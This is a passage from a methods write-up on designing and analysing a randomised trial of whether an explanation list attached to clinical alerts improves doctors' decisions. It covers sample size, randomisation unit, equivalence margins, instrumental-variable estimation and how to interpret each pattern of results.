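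Running the trial for longer would not solve this problem. The number of doctors needed per arm is

doctors per arm = n × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC] / m

As the number of alerts per doctor (m) grows, the number of doctors needed per arm falls towards n × ICC, which is 5,580 × 0.05 = 279. With 150 doctors per arm, the trial could never reach the planned power. If the ICC were 0.018, 150 per arm would be enough, but only if each doctor responded to about 110 alerts, which would take more than 16 months.

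The opening rate affects the required size of the trial even more. If doctors opened the list for 20% of alerts instead of 40%, the trial would need about 22,600 decisions per arm. The first month would include about 1,000 alerts with the button, enough to estimate the opening rate to within 3 percentage points. The researchers could then revise the trial's size without looking at whether the list was working.

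### Randomising alerts or doctors

Randomising alerts is more efficient because it compares each doctor's decisions with and without the list. However, earlier lists can still influence a doctor's decisions on alerts without one, which can make the list look less useful than it is.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance. Researchers randomised decision-makers in 189 trials and individual decisions in 52. Only 51 trials examined how the effect changed with repeated use or whether it persisted after the assistance stopped.

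They also calculated how much randomising decisions can distort the result. In one of their models, people become more likely to follow advice as they use the algorithm more. After many decisions, the measured effect on accuracy differs from the effect of constant use by

bias = −(1 − s) × (2p − 1) × b

where s is the share of decisions with assistance, p is the share of advice that is correct, and b is the increase in following advice that comes from constant use. The same reasoning can be applied to the list. If half the alerts have it, 60% of the advice is correct and b is 10 percentage points, the trial underestimates the eventual effect by 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 point. That is a large error when the expected effect is 2.4 points.

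Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have assistance, some never do, some start partway through and some stop partway through. This can separate the immediate effect of assistance from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it. But in one set of simulations based on the same model, the design needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising decisions did when b was 10 points, or more than about 175 when b was 20 points.

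With 300 doctors, randomising alerts is the better choice. Chance will have given some doctors more lists than others in recent weeks, so the researchers can still check for carry-over. If the doctors who received more lists respond differently to alerts without one, the lists probably have a lasting effect. This test can easily miss a small effect.

Doctors may also hear the list's contents from colleagues, which dilutes the measured effect. If this happens in a share c of the cases meant to be without the list, the study needs 1 / (1 − c)² times as many alerts. At c = 0.28, the multiplier is about 1.95, the same as for randomising doctors with an ICC of 0.05. *Evaluation of a decision aid for prenatal testing of fetal abnormalities* cites a proposed rule with a similar threshold, under which contamination above 30% can justify randomising groups. With an ICC of 0.018, the two methods would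 need the same number of alerts at about 14% contamination.

Another problem is that patients in both arms share the same doctors. Mann (2023) warns in *Negative Spillover* that an alert can draw staff towards some patients at the expense of others. His examples include a trial in which an additional sepsis alert appeared to halve deaths in intensive care. The risk is smaller here because every patient has an alert, but if the list prompts doctors to spend longer with one patient, another may wait. The researchers should check whether patients without the list are treated more slowly than similar patients were before the trial.

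### Comparing everyone as assigned

The primary comparison includes every eligible alert in the arm to which the software assigned it, whether or not anyone opened the list:

effect of offering the list = share correct when assigned the list − share correct when assigned no list

A hospital needs this figure because it can offer the list but can't make doctors read it. The calculation should allow for similarities among decisions made by the same doctor. The researchers also compare how often doctors follow correct and wrong advice in each arm to see whether the list makes them more selective.

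### When a null result means no useful effect

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large enough to matter. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the difference in treatment failure was not significant (p = 0.13), but the confidence interval included a reduction of almost half in the odds of failure. To conclude that the list makes no useful difference, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest effect in either direction that they would consider too small to matter.

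Doctors, managers and patient representatives should agree on the margin before the trial. Suppose they choose 2 percentage points, because they think a smaller improvement would not justify the extra button. The researchers can call the two versions equivalent only if the whole 95% interval lies between −2 and +2 points.

With 5,580 alerts per arm, the interval extends about 1.7 points either way, so it would fit inside the margin only if the estimate were within 0.3 points of zero. If the list truly has no effect, the number of alerts needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

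n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.02² ≈ 11,000 per arm

The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the interval has to stay inside the margin at both ends. The trial would take about 11 months, and its interval would extend 1.2 points either way. These are some possible results:

| Estimated effect (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +0.4 points (−0.8 to 1.6) | No worthwhile effect |
| +1.0 points (−0.2 to 2.2) | Inconclusive, though not significant |
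| +1.5 points (0.3 to 2.7) | Some benefit, possibly too small to matter |
| +3.4 points (2.2 to 4.6) | Worthwhile benefit |

Equivalence in correct responses doesn't show that doctors ignored the list, because they may have followed both correct and wrong advice more often. The researchers should also set margins for those two rates. Each rate comes from only some of the alerts, so its interval will be wider.

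### The effect when doctors open the list

Doctors choose when to open the list, so comparing alerts where they opened it with alerts where they didn't is as misleading as the same kind of comparison with gaze data. Suppose the list has no effect, but doctors respond correctly to 80% of alerts on quiet shifts and 60% on busy ones, and open the list more often on quiet shifts. They would then be correct more often when they opened the list, which would make it look helpful.

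| | Alerts | List opened | Correct when opened | Correct when not opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet shifts | 1,000 | 600 | 480 of 600 | 320 of 400 |
| Busy shifts | 1,000 | 200 | 120 of 200 | 480 of 800 |
| All shifts | 2,000 | 800 | 600 of 800 (75%) | 800 of 1,200 (67%) |

The useless list appears to improve accuracy by 8 points. Adjusting for how busy the shift was would correct the estimate in this example, but doctors also differ in curiosity, tiredness and confidence, which the software doesn't record.

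An instrumental-variable analysis avoids this comparison. It uses the random assignment, called the instrument, to estimate the effect in cases where doctors open the list because it is offered:

effect when opened = difference in correct responses between arms / difference in opening rates between arms

If offering the list raises correct responses by 2.4 points and the opening rate from 0% to 40%, the estimated effect of opening the list is 2.4 / 0.4 = 6 points. With 11,000 alerts per arm, the interval runs from about 3 to 9 points. If a software fault let doctors open the list for 5% of the alerts meant to be without it, the difference in correct responses between arms would shrink to 2.1 points and the difference in opening rates to 35 points, so the estimate would still be 2.1 / 0.35 = 6 points.

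The estimate depends on several assumptions. *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* lists random assignment, an effect of assignment on who takes the treatment, and no effect of one person's assignment on another's outcome. The software guarantees random assignment, and the log shows whether the button changes the opening rate. Carry-over and conversations between colleagues would violate the third assumption.

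Another assumption, monotonicity, rules out people who would take the treatment only if they were not assigned to it. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* calls such people defiers. There should be almost none here, since doctors normally can't open the list without a button.

The assumption most likely to fail is the exclusion restriction, which requires that the button affect decisions only if someone opens the list. A doctor might trust the alert more just because it offers reasons. *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* gives a formula that can allow for this:

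effect when opened = [overall effect − (1 − share opened) × effect when unopened] / share opened

If the unopened button itself raised correct responses by 1 point, the estimate would fall from 6 points to (2.4 − 0.6 × 1) / 0.4 = 4.5 points. The trial can't measure this effect separately, so the researchers should report the estimate for several plausible values of it.

Even if every assumption holds, the estimate applies only to cases in which doctors choose to open the list. Doctors who had to read it for every alert might benefit less, or lose time they need for other patients.

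Researchers might also want to divide the measured effect by the change in how often doctors follow the advice, as Wang and Baiocchi do to study decisions in which people defer to an algorithm. Their method assumes that the assistance never leads anyone to reject a recommendation they would otherwise have followed. An explanation is supposed to do that when the advice is wrong, so the method doesn't suit this trial.

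### What each pattern of results supports

The next step depends on whether doctors opened the list before responding, whether the list changed how often they followed the advice, and whether they became more selective. In this table, "no change" means the intervals for following correct advice and for following wrong advice both lie inside their margins.

| List opened in time? | Decisions changed? | Selectivity improved? | Conclusion | Next step |
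|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | No change | No | Offering this list doesn't help, but its contents remain largely untested | Change its timing or position and repeat stage two |
| Rarely | Yes | Yes or no | The button's presence, conversations or missed openings may explain the change | Check the log and observe some shifts |
| Often | No change | No | Doctors see the list, but it has no worthwhile effect on their decisions | Remove it or test another explanation in stage one |
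| Often | Unclear, with wide intervals | Unclear | The trial is inconclusive | Continue the trial or combine it with another |
| Often | Yes | Yes | The list helps doctors tell correct advice from wrong | Keep it if correct responses also improve by a worthwhile amount, and monitor its use |
| Often | Yes, doctors follow all advice more | No | The list persuades doctors without helping them spot errors | Redesign it to make errors easier to see, even if accuracy rose |
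| Often | Yes, doctors follow all advice less | No | The list makes doctors doubt the alert in general | Find out what they distrust and revise the list |
| Often | Yes | No, it fell | The list makes doctors worse at judging the advice | Remove it and return to stage one |
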